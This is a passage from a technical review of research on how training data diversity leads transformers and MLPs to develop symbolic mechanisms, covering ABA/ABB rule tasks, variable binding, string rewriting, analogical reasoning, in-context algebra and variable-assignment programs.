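All four results support the same conclusion, but they are not equally informative. Models trained on only 200 prompts learned those prompts and failed on new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. The vocabulary had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts can contain at most 800 of them, so almost every test prompt included a token that wasn't in the training data. With 100,000 prompts, each token appeared about 40 times. The experiment therefore varied the number of tokens that appeared in training along with the number of examples, and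 it doesn't show which method a model learns when two would both work.

In the role-token bias experiment, accuracy on new prompts like those in training stayed near its ceiling at every level of bias, while the flip rate fell from 98% without bias to near 0% at full bias, where every token has only one role. Models that performed similarly on such prompts had different internal representations.

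The 98% is a little hard to reconcile with Li and Webb's vocabulary experiment, however. They show how these models developed during training for a vocabulary of 100, but the vocabulary experiment gives a flip rate of only 5% at that size without any bias. Li and Webb don't say whether the 98% comes from a larger vocabulary or from a later point in training, though either is possible, and the bias experiment did use 5 million training prompts instead of 2 million.

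Li and Webb attribute the accuracy of the 100-token models in the vocabulary experiment to a non-symbolic solution based on first-order statistics, meaning associations with single tokens. But without role-token bias, every token is equally likely to appear under either rule, so no single token helps predict the rule. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore combine information from at least two tokens.

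One possibility is that it memorizes finished triples. With 50 tokens there are only 4,900 of them (50 × 49 choices of tokens, times two rules). A model that had stored the rule for each triple would also succeed on new prompts, because a new prompt usually combines a familiar triple with a new query. The number of repetitions fits this explanation:

| Vocabulary | Possible triples | Average appearances of each in 2 million prompts | Flip rate |
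|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | close to 100% |
| 10,000 | about 200 million | 0.01 | close to 100% |

This is only a possibility, because nobody has worked out what the small-vocabulary models compute. They might even compare the tokens properly, but do so at the last position instead of the third, and the intervention would not detect that.

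The rules experiment changed the length of the rules as well as their number. The two-rule condition uses the usual ABA and ABB, whereas the ten rules are all five tokens long (ABABA, ABABB, ABCBA, AABBA and so on). The models with ten rules were therefore also trained on longer examples with more repeated items, and Li and Webb intervened at the fifth token instead of the third. Memorization is also harder with ten rules because each example appears less often. If the ten rules are equally common, a particular ABABA example appears about 20 times in 2 million prompts, compared with 101 times for a particular ABA triple. Training on ABABA and ABABB alone would show how much of the rise from 5% to 95% comes from the number of rules.

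### Swapping the roles of the tokens

Li and Webb also tested the models trained with role-token bias on prompts in which the two halves of the vocabulary swapped roles. With a vocabulary of 100, models trained without bias did well, but models trained at full bias failed. With a large vocabulary, models passed the test at every level of bias.

That last result is surprising because at full bias no training example contradicts the shortcut. The likely reason resembles the one in Kawata and colleagues' trigger task. To use the shortcut, a model has to learn which half each token belongs to, and with 10,000 tokens it gets a hundredth as much practice on each as it does with 100. A model that treats all tokens alike, however, can practice comparing the items on every prompt. A larger vocabulary can therefore discourage a shortcut even when it fits all the training data.

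Passing the test doesn't quite prove that a model compares the items. Suppose "iac" and "ptest" belong to the half that filled A in training, and "ilege" and "yi" to the half that filled B. A reversed ABA prompt is "ilege iac ilege yi ptest", and the right answer is "yi". A model that infers the rule from the third token's half would classify this prompt as ABB, because "ilege" is from the B half, and wrongly answer "ptest". A model could instead have learned to choose whichever query token comes from the same half as the third token. It would answer "yi" here and be correct on every reversed prompt. Prompts with all their tokens from one half would expose this method.

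The flip rate helps here because Li and Webb measured it in the bias experiment on reversed prompts, using rule vectors from prompts that kept the training roles. A model that infers the rule from which half the third token belongs to already gives the opposite rule's answer on these prompts. The intervention pushes the model further toward that answer, so each prompt should count as a flip.

| Method | Accuracy on reversed prompts | Flip rate on reversed prompts |
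|---|---|---|
| Compares the items | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the rule from the third token's half | 0% | 100% |
| Chooses the query token from the third token's half | 100% | 0% |
| Reported result with 100 tokens at full bias | low | near 0% |

Neither simple shortcut fits both reported results. The models may mix several methods, or the reversed prompts may be so unfamiliar that the models produce an unrelated token. The experiment is good evidence that these models did not learn the rule, but it does not show what they learned instead.

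### The late rise and the effect of model size

The flip rates of 0% and 5% for small vocabularies were measured at a single point in training. When Li and Webb kept training these models long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. With vocabularies of 500 tokens or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together from the start. Vocabulary size therefore affected how soon the symbolic signature appeared, but even a 50-token vocabulary produced it after enough training.

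Li and Webb compare the delay to *grokking*, in which a model switches to a general solution long after its training accuracy has levelled off. In grokking, accuracy on new examples is usually poor until the switch, but these models already did well on new prompts before the change, and only the intervention revealed it.

The delay also depends on the size of the model. Li and Webb trained a transformer with two layers, two heads per layer and about half a million weights on the 50-token task. When its accuracy converged, it already showed the symbolic signature, with a flip rate of 96%, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model at the same stage. The 12-layer model reached 95% accuracy much earlier than the small one, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise as its accuracy did.

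Their explanation is that a small model lacks the capacity for the statistical solution. This is plausible, but if that solution is a table of 4,900 triples with one of two rules for each, half a million weights should be enough to store it. The small model may find the table harder to learn, or it may have fewer routes for information about the rule to bypass the third token. Either way, models trained on the same data reached the same accuracy through different mechanisms, so diversity was not the only factor.

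Longer training doesn't always favour the abstract solution. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) describes language models that first learned to generalize to unseen tokens and later lost the ability. Li and Webb's tests were different because they used only tokens from the training vocabulary. Still, the two results mean that one cannot assume from a single checkpoint that a symbolic mechanism is permanent or absent.

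### What a swappable rule vector shows

Yang and colleagues' definition of a symbolic mechanism requires invariance and indirection. The flip rate is good evidence of invariance, because one average vector works for many tokens, but it is weaker evidence of indirection. With two rules and a fixed layout, "the third token has role B", "the rule is ABB" and "copy the fifth token" always occur together, and a vector with any of these meanings would produce flips. The models have to retrieve a token they were not given in the finished triple, but they only choose between two known positions.

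The triple's position never varies either, so a model with a flip rate of 100% might still fail if one extra token at the start of the prompt moved the triple one place to the right. Kawata and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect this, since it shows that a network trained on too narrow a range of positions can rely on position.

This may also explain why the later parts of the pretrained circuit are missing. Li and Webb found no *symbolic induction heads*, which predict the next role from the pattern of earlier roles, and no *retrieval heads*, which fetch the token that fills it. They suggest that models might need a greater variety of rules, and more uncertainty about which rule applies, to develop these heads, but have not tested this. The experiments so far show what encourages a network to represent a rule abstractly, but not what produces the rest of the circuit in a large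 language model.

### Networks without attention

Li and Webb next tested whether the transformer's design was responsible. They trained three altered transformers with a vocabulary of 10,000. One had separate MLP weights for each position, and another used a single matrix to produce the queries, keys and values. Both reached a flip rate of 100%, as did the standard transformer. The third computed attention scores with a small neural network instead of the product of query and key. Its flip rate averaged about 90% and varied more between runs.

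Li and Webb also trained an MLP, which has no attention. It adds a position vector to each token's vector, concatenates the results and processes them together. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. On the reversed-role test, it behaved like the transformers. With 100 tokens, its accuracy fell as bias increased, but with 10,000 it stayed perfect. The MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the primary driver of symbolic mechanisms.

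The flip rate is somewhat less informative for the MLP than for the transformer. In a transformer, the change at the third token has to travel to the last position before it affects the answer. The MLP has no separate vector for the third token, so Li and Webb added the rule vector to its entire hidden state at every block. In the later blocks, that vector may only encode the decision to copy the fourth or fifth token. They acknowledge that how the MLP reaches this decision is an open question. The behavioural results are better evidence that the MLP learned something general.

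The MLP's success is consistent with the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that MLPs fail on tokens missing from the training data, because Li and Webb's test prompts, including the reversed ones, used the training vocabulary. With 5 million prompts and 10,000 tokens, each token appeared in about 2,000 prompts.

The token encoding also differs. The proof depends on swapping C and D in the second position only, which turns CC into CD. Li and Webb's MLP uses the same embedding for a token wherever it occurs, so swapping C and D changes both positions and turns CC into DD, which is still a "same" pair. Because the swap no longer changes the answer, the proof doesn't apply to this network.

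*MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) makes this objection to the theorem and supports it with an experiment on tokens that really were unseen. An MLP with a shared embedding learned to classify pairs as same or different using half of the symbols, and was tested on the other half. Accuracy was well above chance with more than about 512 symbols in total, and nearly perfect with more than about 4,096. An MLP can therefore apply a relation to new symbols if the input format allows it and the training vocabulary is large enough.

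Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) had reached a similar conclusion in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*. They insisted on separate training and test vocabularies, because a network can do well on overlapping ones by memorizing facts about particular items. They agreed with Marcus, and argued mathematically, that networks with one-hot inputs could not extend equality to new items. Their networks did learn equality when each item was instead a random vector. A modified recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, also learned to produce ABA sequences with new items after seeing only correct examples.

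It may seem odd that a network can handle a vector it has never met. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, give a solution by hand that needs only four hidden units. For two symbol vectors *z* and *z′*, it computes

*f* = |sum(*z* + *z′*)| − *ρ*·|sum(*z* − *z′*)|,

where sum adds up the entries of a vector and *ρ* is a positive weight. A positive result means "same". If the vectors are identical, the second term is zero and the answer is right. If they are two different random vectors, the two sums tend to be of similar size, and a large *ρ* makes the result negative in most cases. The chance of a correct "different" is (2/π)·arctan(*ρ*), which is 50% when *ρ* = 1 and about 94% when *ρ* = 10. Nothing in the formula refers to a particular symbol.

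Whether training finds such a solution from a few symbols depends on what Tong and Pehlevan call *learning richness*, or how much a network's internal representations change during training. Experimenters can adjust it by scaling the output and the learning rate. In the rich regime, the hidden weights take on the structure of the hand-built solution. The approximate formula for accuracy on new symbols gives about 97% after training on five symbols, regardless of the vectors' dimension, and simulations agreed well with it.

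In the lazy regime, the hidden weights barely move from their random starting values. The upper bound on the error shrinks with exp(−*L*/*d*²), where *L* is the number of training symbols and *d* is the number of dimensions. At worst, the number of symbols has to grow with the square of the number of dimensions. For *d* = 64, that square is 4,096, but this isn't an exact requirement because the bound leaves out constants.

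The same architecture may need five symbols or a great many to learn the same task, depending on how it is trained. This qualifies the claim that data diversity is the primary driver. Li and Webb used one learning rate for nearly all their models, so we can't tell from their experiments how much their thresholds (500 tokens, 100,000 prompts) depend on the training settings. More richness is also not always better. When Tong and Pehlevan trained networks to judge whether two photographs showed the same class of object, the richest network did worst, possibly because it overfitted.

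### Binding entities to attributes

Li and Webb's second task tests variable binding with inputs structured like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", but using arbitrary tokens with new pairings in each sequence. At the final "Bob", the intervention subtracts the average vector for questions about the second pair and adds the average vector for questions about the first. If the answer changes from "tall" to "friendly", the prompt counts as a flip.

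Patching supports the binding-ID account. The answer to both "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" is "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one prompt and second in the other. When Li and Webb copied the outputs of individual heads at the final "Alice" from one prompt to the other, two heads in the first layer shifted the answer toward "tall". Their outputs carried a tag for Alice's pair in the original prompt, which matched Bob's pair in the new one. The tag might just be the pair's position. The heads that retrieve the attribute were spread over several later layers.

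Here too, a standard transformer and an MLP both reached a flip rate of 100%. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near its ceiling with all larger vocabularies. Five tokens allow at most 800 prompts, few enough for a model to memorize the whole task. The ABA/ABB models had a flip rate of only 5% even with 100 tokens, so the variety needed depends heavily on the task.

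Role-token bias lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%. In this task, full bias means that some tokens are always entities and the rest are always attributes. Unlike in the ABA/ABB task, this doesn't reveal the answer, because knowing that "Alice" is always an entity doesn't help a model decide whether she is friendly or tall. Each token's position also already shows whether it is an entity or an attribute. It is therefore harder to explain the drop by saying that the model learned a shortcut instead of the rule. Ordinary English also has a strong bias of this kind, since personal names are rarely used as adjectives, yet Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in models trained on natural text.

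## Training experiments that vary rules, relations and token meanings

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, trained small transformers to rewrite strings of letters. They varied the number of rewriting rules while keeping the total amount of training data the same. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of rules than Li and Webb's later comparison of two rules with ten, where the rules also differed in length.

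### Rewriting a string by a given rule

Each input consists of three strings, *x*, *y* and *z*, and the network has to replace the leftmost *x* in *z* with *y* and copy everything else. For example, the rule an → o turns "banana" into "boana". The second "an" stays as it is because the rule applies only once.

Unlike in the ABA puzzle, the input states the rule, so the network doesn't have to work it out. The network has to learn a procedure that works for any values of the variables *x*, *y* and *z*. Each "rule" is one choice of values for *x* and *y*, so a thousand rewriting rules are more like a thousand pairs of tokens in the ABA puzzle than like a thousand patterns such as ABA, ABB and ABCBA.

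Zhang and colleagues chose the task because rewriting is the basic operation of a Markov algorithm, an ordered list of rewriting rules that a machine applies repeatedly. For example, repeating the single rule ba → ab sorts any string of a's and b's alphabetically. Longer lists can express any computation, so a network that rewrote strings without error could in theory run any program one step at a time.

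The networks had six layers and a vocabulary of 29 tokens (the letters and three markers). In most experiments the strings were 50 letters long and the patterns 20. Every training set in the main experiment contained one million examples, so more rules meant fewer strings per rule. Networks trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to unseen rules, even with more than 3,000 strings per rule, while those trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a few. Accuracy rose sharply at around 400 rules, though elsewhere Zhang and colleagues give 500 as the minimum.

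The size of the training set was fixed, so the improvement can't come from more training data. The networks also can't have succeeded by memorizing rules, because there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible patterns of 20 letters and an unseen pattern will rarely resemble a familiar one. The result is good behavioural evidence that the networks use a procedure that works on variables, but Zhang and colleagues didn't look for that procedure inside them.

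In a second version of the task, *x* is sometimes missing from *z*, and the network should then return *z* unchanged. These cases made up between 10% and 50% of the training data. Networks trained on fewer than about 400 rules copied every input. Copying is easy to learn because it is the right response for every rule when *x* is missing. With 100,000 examples, 100 rules and *x* missing from 10% of cases, 10,000 examples require copying, while each rule has only 900 examples of a replacement. Zhang and colleagues scored copying and replacement separately because a network that always copies gets every copying case right and every replacement wrong. The proportion of copying cases had little effect on how many rules the networks needed.

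Real datasets contain some tasks far more often than others, so Zhang and colleagues also made some rules much more frequent than the rest. With 10,000 rules or more, this did little harm. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply once the distribution became very uneven. They attribute the drop to more than half of the rules becoming too rare to contribute, which left fewer than the 500 needed.

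That explanation is questionable. By their formula, the rarest of the 1,000 rules still has about 200 examples at the point where they locate the drop, and a handful per rule was enough in the main experiment. The drop may instead have occurred because a few frequent rules took up too much of the training. A long list of rarer rules could make up for the imbalance, which a measure like *ρ* would not have predicted because it depends only on the most frequent filler.

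### Restricted rules and varied strings

The number of rules is a poor guide when all the rules look alike. Zhang and colleagues restricted *x* and *y* to patterns from three families:

- repeated letters, such as aaabbbccc
- repeated groups, such as abcabc
- mirrored groups, such as abccbaabc

The number *k* is how many times the letters or groups repeat, and a higher *k* leaves fewer possible patterns. The networks were trained on patterns with a high *k* and then tested on patterns with a low *k*. An earlier version of the study, *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024), also reports that networks trained on one family could apply unseen rules with the same *k*, but their accuracy at a lower *k* was always zero.

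Training on repeated letters and repeated groups together didn't help, but networks trained on all three families succeeded even on rules with no restriction. They needed more rules than before, failing completely with 500 and reaching high accuracy with 5,000. A higher *k* in training also made the task harder.

One possible reason is that restricted patterns contain redundant letters. A network that has only seen letters in threes can find aaabbbccc by checking only every third letter. This shortcut fails on ordinary patterns, and a mixture of families makes it less useful. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They report only one pair of families, so it isn't clear whether three families are necessary or whether the mirrored patterns explain the result.

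The training strings matter as well as the rules. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how many times *x* occurred in each training string, then tested on strings with 1 to 20 occurrences. The table gives the accuracy on unseen rules.

| Occurrences of *x* in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
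| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

If *x* occurs only once in every training string, the data don't show whether to replace the first occurrence, the last one or all of them. Some of the errors in the first row may therefore come from a reasonable but wrong reading of the task. The last row shows that one kind of diversity can partly substitute for another. Networks trained on 500 rules with varied strings did better than those trained on 1,000 rules with a single occurrence per string. But networks trained on 200 rules still failed, however varied the strings were.

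All these rules use fixed letters. A follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), extends the task to rules in which *x* and *y* stand for abstract structures, such as *a*², which can stand for any squared term. Each rule then contains its own variable, which brings the task closer to learning many abstract rules.

### Fine-tuning pretrained models

A pretrained language model can usually already replace one string with another, so success at that task wouldn't show what further training had taught it. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second step, in which the model encrypts the new word by shifting each letter a given number of places in the alphabet. If the instruction is to replace "cat" with "dog" and shift by one, "the cat slept" becomes "the eph slept".

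They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 40,000 examples. In the test, the model had to replace words that it had never had to replace in training. When trained on few rules, it learned only to return the sentence unchanged when there was nothing to replace, but with more rules it also learned to make the replacements. This suggests that variety in the rules also matters for a model that already has the component skills.

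Their last test was of a practical skill, writing code from a description. They started with 20,000 coding examples and replaced some with general instructions on many subjects besides code. The scores below are averages over four coding benchmarks.

| General instructions among the 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
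| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

A small share of general instructions improved both models by about three points, but a larger share erased most of that gain in one of them. The published scores for 4,000 general instructions are identical for the two models, which is probably a copying error. Zhang and colleagues report only one score per mixture, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The experiment also has little bearing on symbolic mechanisms, because general instructions could help a model understand what a user wants without changing how it handles variables.

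### Analogies between two sets of entities

None of these experiments varied the relations between items. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, did so with a task about two sets of entities that have the same structure. Suppose that in one office Anna manages Ben and Ben trains Cleo, and in another Dora manages Emil and Emil trains Fay. The training data contain three kinds of facts:

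- An *atomic fact* states one relation: Anna, manages, Ben.
- A *compositional fact* follows two relations in a row: Anna, manages, trains, Cleo.
- An *analogical fact* links an entity to the one with the same place in the other set: Anna, counterpart, Dora.

The network has to predict the last item. In the analogy test, it might be given "Ben, counterpart" and have to predict "Emil", even though that fact was not in its training data. It can infer the answer because Emil's relations to Dora and Fay are the same as Ben's to Anna and Cleo. "Counterpart" is a single special token, which Minegishi and colleagues call a *functor*, after the mathematical term for a structure-preserving mapping.

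In the real dataset, entities and relations are arbitrary tokens, and every ordered pair of entities within a set has a relation. The default setup uses 20 entities, 10,000 possible relations, and a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The transformer first learned the training facts, then unseen compositions, and finally analogies.

Minegishi and colleagues found that composition was fairly robust to changes in the data, but analogy was not. The network never learned analogy with 100 relations, and adding entities delayed it, even relative to composition. Analogy also failed when they held out 90% of the analogical facts or removed too many of the atomic facts.

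Varied relations probably help because they make pairs of entities easier to identify. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs. If the dataset draws their relations from 10,000 tokens, two pairs within a set will rarely share one, so each relation token almost uniquely identifies a pair and its counterpart in the other set. With 100 tokens, one would expect about 36 shared-token coincidences. This explanation agrees with Minegishi and colleagues' view that varied relations help the network tell entities apart. If so, the network had more distinctive labels to learn from rather than more kinds of relation.

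The result for held-out facts is limited evidence because twenty entities give only ten analogical facts under the definition above. Holding out 90% of them leaves one training example of what "counterpart" means, and holding out the default 10% leaves one fact to test. Minegishi and colleagues averaged over three runs, which doesn't add many test cases. Their experiments with 100 entities are more convincing. Analogy also emerged in those, whether they divided the entities into two, four or five sets.

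With 1,000 relations, the network learned the analogies, but as training continued, the probability of the correct answer gradually fell and the internal structure that had supported it broke down. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the network began to fit the training data too closely. They had turned off weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights, so it can't have caused the decline. They describe 1,000 as a very large number of relations, but it is a tenth of their default, so the decline isn't obviously a result of too much variety.

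Training settings mattered as much as the data. Moderate weight decay made analogy appear sooner, while a large amount prevented it. Networks with 64-dimensional vectors almost never learned it. Networks with 128 or 256 dimensions were more successful, but 512 dimensions made it harder to learn again. Deeper networks did badly until Minegishi and colleagues adjusted the learning rate.

### Analogy as vector addition

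The network's solution depends on where training places the entities' embeddings. Suppose each embedding has only two dimensions, with Anna at (1, 2) and Dora at (4, 3). The step from Anna to Dora is (3, 1). If Ben is at (2, 0) and the two sets have the same arrangement, Emil will be at (5, 1), the same step from Ben. A network that has learned this step can find any entity's counterpart by adding the step to that entity's embedding.

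In the transformer, the step is the vector of the "counterpart" token, *f*. Attention at that token retrieves the vector of the source entity, *e_s*, and the residual stream adds it to *f*. The sum is close to the vector of the target, *e_t*:

*e_t* ≈ *e_s* + *f*.

Minegishi and colleagues measured the arrangement with *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between the embeddings of counterparts. For Anna and Dora in the example, the squared distance is 3² + 1² = 10. Before the network became good at analogies, the energy fell and attention from "counterpart" to the source entity tended to rise.

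Low energy shows that counterparts are close together, but the steps between them may not be parallel. A second measure therefore compares the direction of *f* with the direction from each source to its target. These directions became more similar as accuracy improved. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that most of this evidence is correlational and that intervening on the vectors would be a stronger test.

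They found a similar pattern in Gemma 2, Google's family of pretrained models, but the energy fell from layer to layer within a single prompt instead of during training. The correct answer became more likely as the energy fell. However, the ability depended heavily on the prompt's format. The 2-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer a probability of 74% on the main prompt, but only 9% when they removed the brackets and letters that marked the entities.

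This solution is general in that the same step works for every entity. But it requires each entity to have a suitable embedding, which the network builds from many facts about that entity. A token that first appeared in a prompt would have no such embedding. The mechanism is therefore less abstract than variable binding, which doesn't depend on what a token meant during training.

### Tokens whose meaning changes

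One way to stop a network from storing the answer in its embeddings is to give the tokens no lasting meaning. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *In-Context Algebra* with *groups*, sets whose elements combine in pairs according to certain laws. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition. On a clock with only the hours 0, 1 and 2, adding 1 and 2 gives 0.

Todd and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of 200 facts about groups with up to 10 elements, written with 16 tokens whose meanings changed between sequences. In one sequence, k might stand for 0, b for 1 and m for 2, so in addition modulo 3, 1 + 1 = 2 becomes "bb=m" and 1 + 2 = 0 becomes "bm=k". In the next, b might stand for 0, or for an element of a different group. The network had to work out what the tokens meant from the earlier facts in each sequence. It did so almost perfectly,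 even on new groups and on questions whose answers it couldn't copy from an earlier fact.

Besides repeating facts it had already seen, the network used three mechanisms:

1. *Commutative copying* reuses a fact with the two tokens swapped. After "bm=k", the answer to "mb=" is k.
2. *Identity recognition* looks for the element that leaves others unchanged, like 0 in addition. "kb=b" shows that k is this element, so the answer to "km=" is m.
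3. *Closure-based cancellation* proceeds by elimination. After "bb=m" and "bk=b", the possible answers to "bm=" are b, m and k. In a group, combining b with different elements must give different results, so m and b are no longer available and the answer is k.

Todd and colleagues tested all three by intervention. One attention head does most of the copying. When they moved its output from a prompt with a repeated fact into one where copying was impossible, the probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average, compared with at most 0.08 for any other head. For swapped facts, the rise was 0.48.

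The head copies swapped facts even in groups where the order of the elements matters, as it does when one rotates and reflects a square. On swapped facts from these groups, the token the head favoured most was the one it attended to in 97% of cases, but it was correct in only 32.5%. The mechanism works for any token, but the rule it applies doesn't hold for every group.

Identity recognition has two parts. One raises the probability of both tokens in the question, and the other lowers the probability of the identity element, which leaves the correct token as the answer. Todd and colleagues triggered the first part by adding a single vector to the network's activations, and the network then answered with one of the two tokens 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand token look like the identity, the network answered with the right-hand token 96.1% of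 the time.

For cancellation, the researchers found one part of the network's activations that represents the possible answers and another that represents the eliminated ones. Swapping the first part between two sequences changed the answer as predicted in over 99% of cases. This result depends partly on how they found that part, since they trained a procedure to look for one with this effect, but it is still much stronger evidence than a correlation.

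These mechanisms depend on laws that the training groups share. Where copying was impossible, the network reached at most 50% accuracy on *quasigroups*, which obey the cancellation law but need not obey the others. It reached up to 100% on the quasigroup questions that cancellation alone could solve. It almost always failed on *magmas*, which need not obey any of the laws.

The network also didn't learn every law equally well. Associativity, the law that (*xy*)*z* = *x*(*yz*), holds in all groups, yet accuracy on questions that required it was only about 60%. Varied token meanings seem to encourage methods that don't rely on fixed meanings, but they don't determine which method the network learns.

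Todd and colleagues used changing token meanings in all their training data, so they did not compare different amounts of change. They contrast their results with earlier studies of arithmetic in which each token always stood for the same number and the networks learned geometric solutions, such as arranging numbers in a circle. Those studies also differed in other ways, so a direct test would keep the groups and the network the same and vary the share of sequences in which tokens change meaning, much as Li and Webb varied role-token bias.

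The experiments varied how many groups appeared in a sequence. Networks that saw more groups per sequence tended to reach higher accuracy, and sooner, on questions that copying couldn't answer. But each setting had only one training run, and the number of groups also affects how useful copying is. A group with three elements has only nine possible facts, so a sequence of 200 facts from that group alone must repeat them many times. More groups mean fewer repetitions, which may be why the networks learned other methods.

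### Why the thresholds don't transfer

The idea of a minimum diversity of tasks predates the rewriting study. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues studied transformers on *linear regression*. Each prompt gives several pairs of *x* and *y* that follow the same hidden formula, and the network has to predict *y* for a new *x*. Each formula is one task, and they measured diversity by the number of tasks in training. *To See the Unseen* (2026) credits them and others with showing that a network needs a minimum diversity before it generalizes from examples in a prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same change from memorizing to generalizing across many settings, both in regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns.

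*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds a second threshold in regression, this one for how much the tasks differ from one another. Each task can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks came from near the opposite pole. The networks succeeded only when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its pole, well past the equator at 90 degrees. As with the restricted families of rewriting rules, a network can train on many tasks and still fail if they are too similar.

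The thresholds below come from different experiments and count different things.

| Study | What varied | Too little | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Unrestricted rewriting rules | Fewer than 300 | 1,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rewriting rules from three restricted families | 500 | 5,000 |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Relation tokens | 100 | 10,000 |
| Li and Webb | Vocabulary in the ABA/ABB task | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
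| *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* | Spread of regression tasks | Below about 120° | Above about 120° |

Counts of rewriting rules, relation tokens and vocabulary words can't be compared directly. Ten rules were enough for a high flip rate in Li and Webb's experiment, compared with about 400 in the rewriting task, but each of Li and Webb's rules was a pattern that any tokens could fill. The tests also differed, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on unseen rules, whereas Li and Webb measured an internal representation in networks that were already accurate. Even within the rewriting task, accuracy with 1,000 rules was either 94% or 28%, depending on the training strings.

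Some tests may have no diversity threshold above which models succeed. *To See the Unseen* describes transformers that use a modified form of attention to make copying easier and were trained on logic problems. With enough different symbols in training, they could handle a problem with one unseen symbol, but they failed at every level of diversity when all the symbols were unseen.

Increasing one kind of diversity can also reverse the effect of another. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) tests whether a network can use a new verb, "jump", in longer commands. Adding 90 ways of building verb phrases raised average accuracy from 3% to 14% when verb diversity was 10, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when verb diversity was 90. Any threshold for verb phrases would therefore depend on how many verbs the network had seen.

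Training on more tasks can also cause them to interfere with one another. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026), a transformer's accuracy on addition fell from 86% to 35% when the training mixture grew from 8 tasks to 16. The number of examples per task also changed, so variety may not be the cause. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) separates variety from the amount of data more clearly. It uses rules that compute each item in a sequence from earlier ones, and controls the amount of data for each of two rules independently. A small amount of data from the second rule could prevent the network from generalizing on the first, but a larger amount could help it generalize when the first rule's data alone was not enough.

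## How symbolic mechanisms form during training and whether they last

Most of the experiments so far measured networks at the end of training or at one chosen point. Researchers can measure the same network many times during training to see what it did before it learned a rule and whether the earlier method disappeared. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did this with a transformer that learned to follow chains of variable assignments.

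### Following a chain of assignments

Each input is a program of 17 lines. The first 16 lines give each variable a value, which is either a digit or another variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the network has to output. Here is a shortened example:

```
a = 4
d = a
b = 7
c = b
e = c
#e:
```

The last line is a query for the value of e. Finding it takes three steps, from e to c, from c to b, and from b to 7. The lines "a = 4" and "d = a" form a *distractor*, a chain that has no effect on the answer. The real programs require one to four steps.

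This is a better test of indirection than Li and Webb's ABA/ABB task because one variable leads to another and the digit can be on almost any line.

Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 programs. Its accuracy on new programs rose in two jumps, which began at about step 800 and step 14,000.

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
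| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | Up to 56% | Often gives the digit from the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, then over 99.9% | Finds the right value wherever it is |

Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same three phases at similar points. The network did just as well when the researchers left 10% of the variable-digit combinations out of the training data, so it can't have relied on memorized pairs such as b and 7.

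In the middle phase, a network that used the first-line shortcut would answer 4 in the example, although the right answer is 7. If the last line asked for d instead, the network would still answer 4, which would be right.

### Where the first-line shortcut came from

The shortcut worked because of how Wu and colleagues generated the programs. The first line always contained a digit, since there was no earlier variable to refer to. Each later line had a 30% chance of using a digit and a 70% chance of using an existing variable. The probability of extending a chain was proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one.

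Chains that started early therefore tended to become the longest. The generator was also more likely to pick a variable from a long chain for the last line, so the answer was often the digit at the top of the program. In the middle phase, the network was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line and about 65% of the time when it was on the second. It did worse on one-step programs, where the answer could be anywhere.

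The preference for long chains was meant to prevent a shortcut. In early experiments with fewer distractors, shorter chains or no such preference, models could solve the task without tracking the assignments, for example by choosing the value of the longest chain. Programs with several long chains prevented that method from working, but they also made the first line more informative.

Wu and colleagues give no figures for those early experiments, and they did not vary data diversity in the main study. Their results show how a network can move from a shortcut to a general method, but not how varied the data must be for this to happen. A direct test would vary only how often the answer is on the first line.

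### How the value reaches the answer

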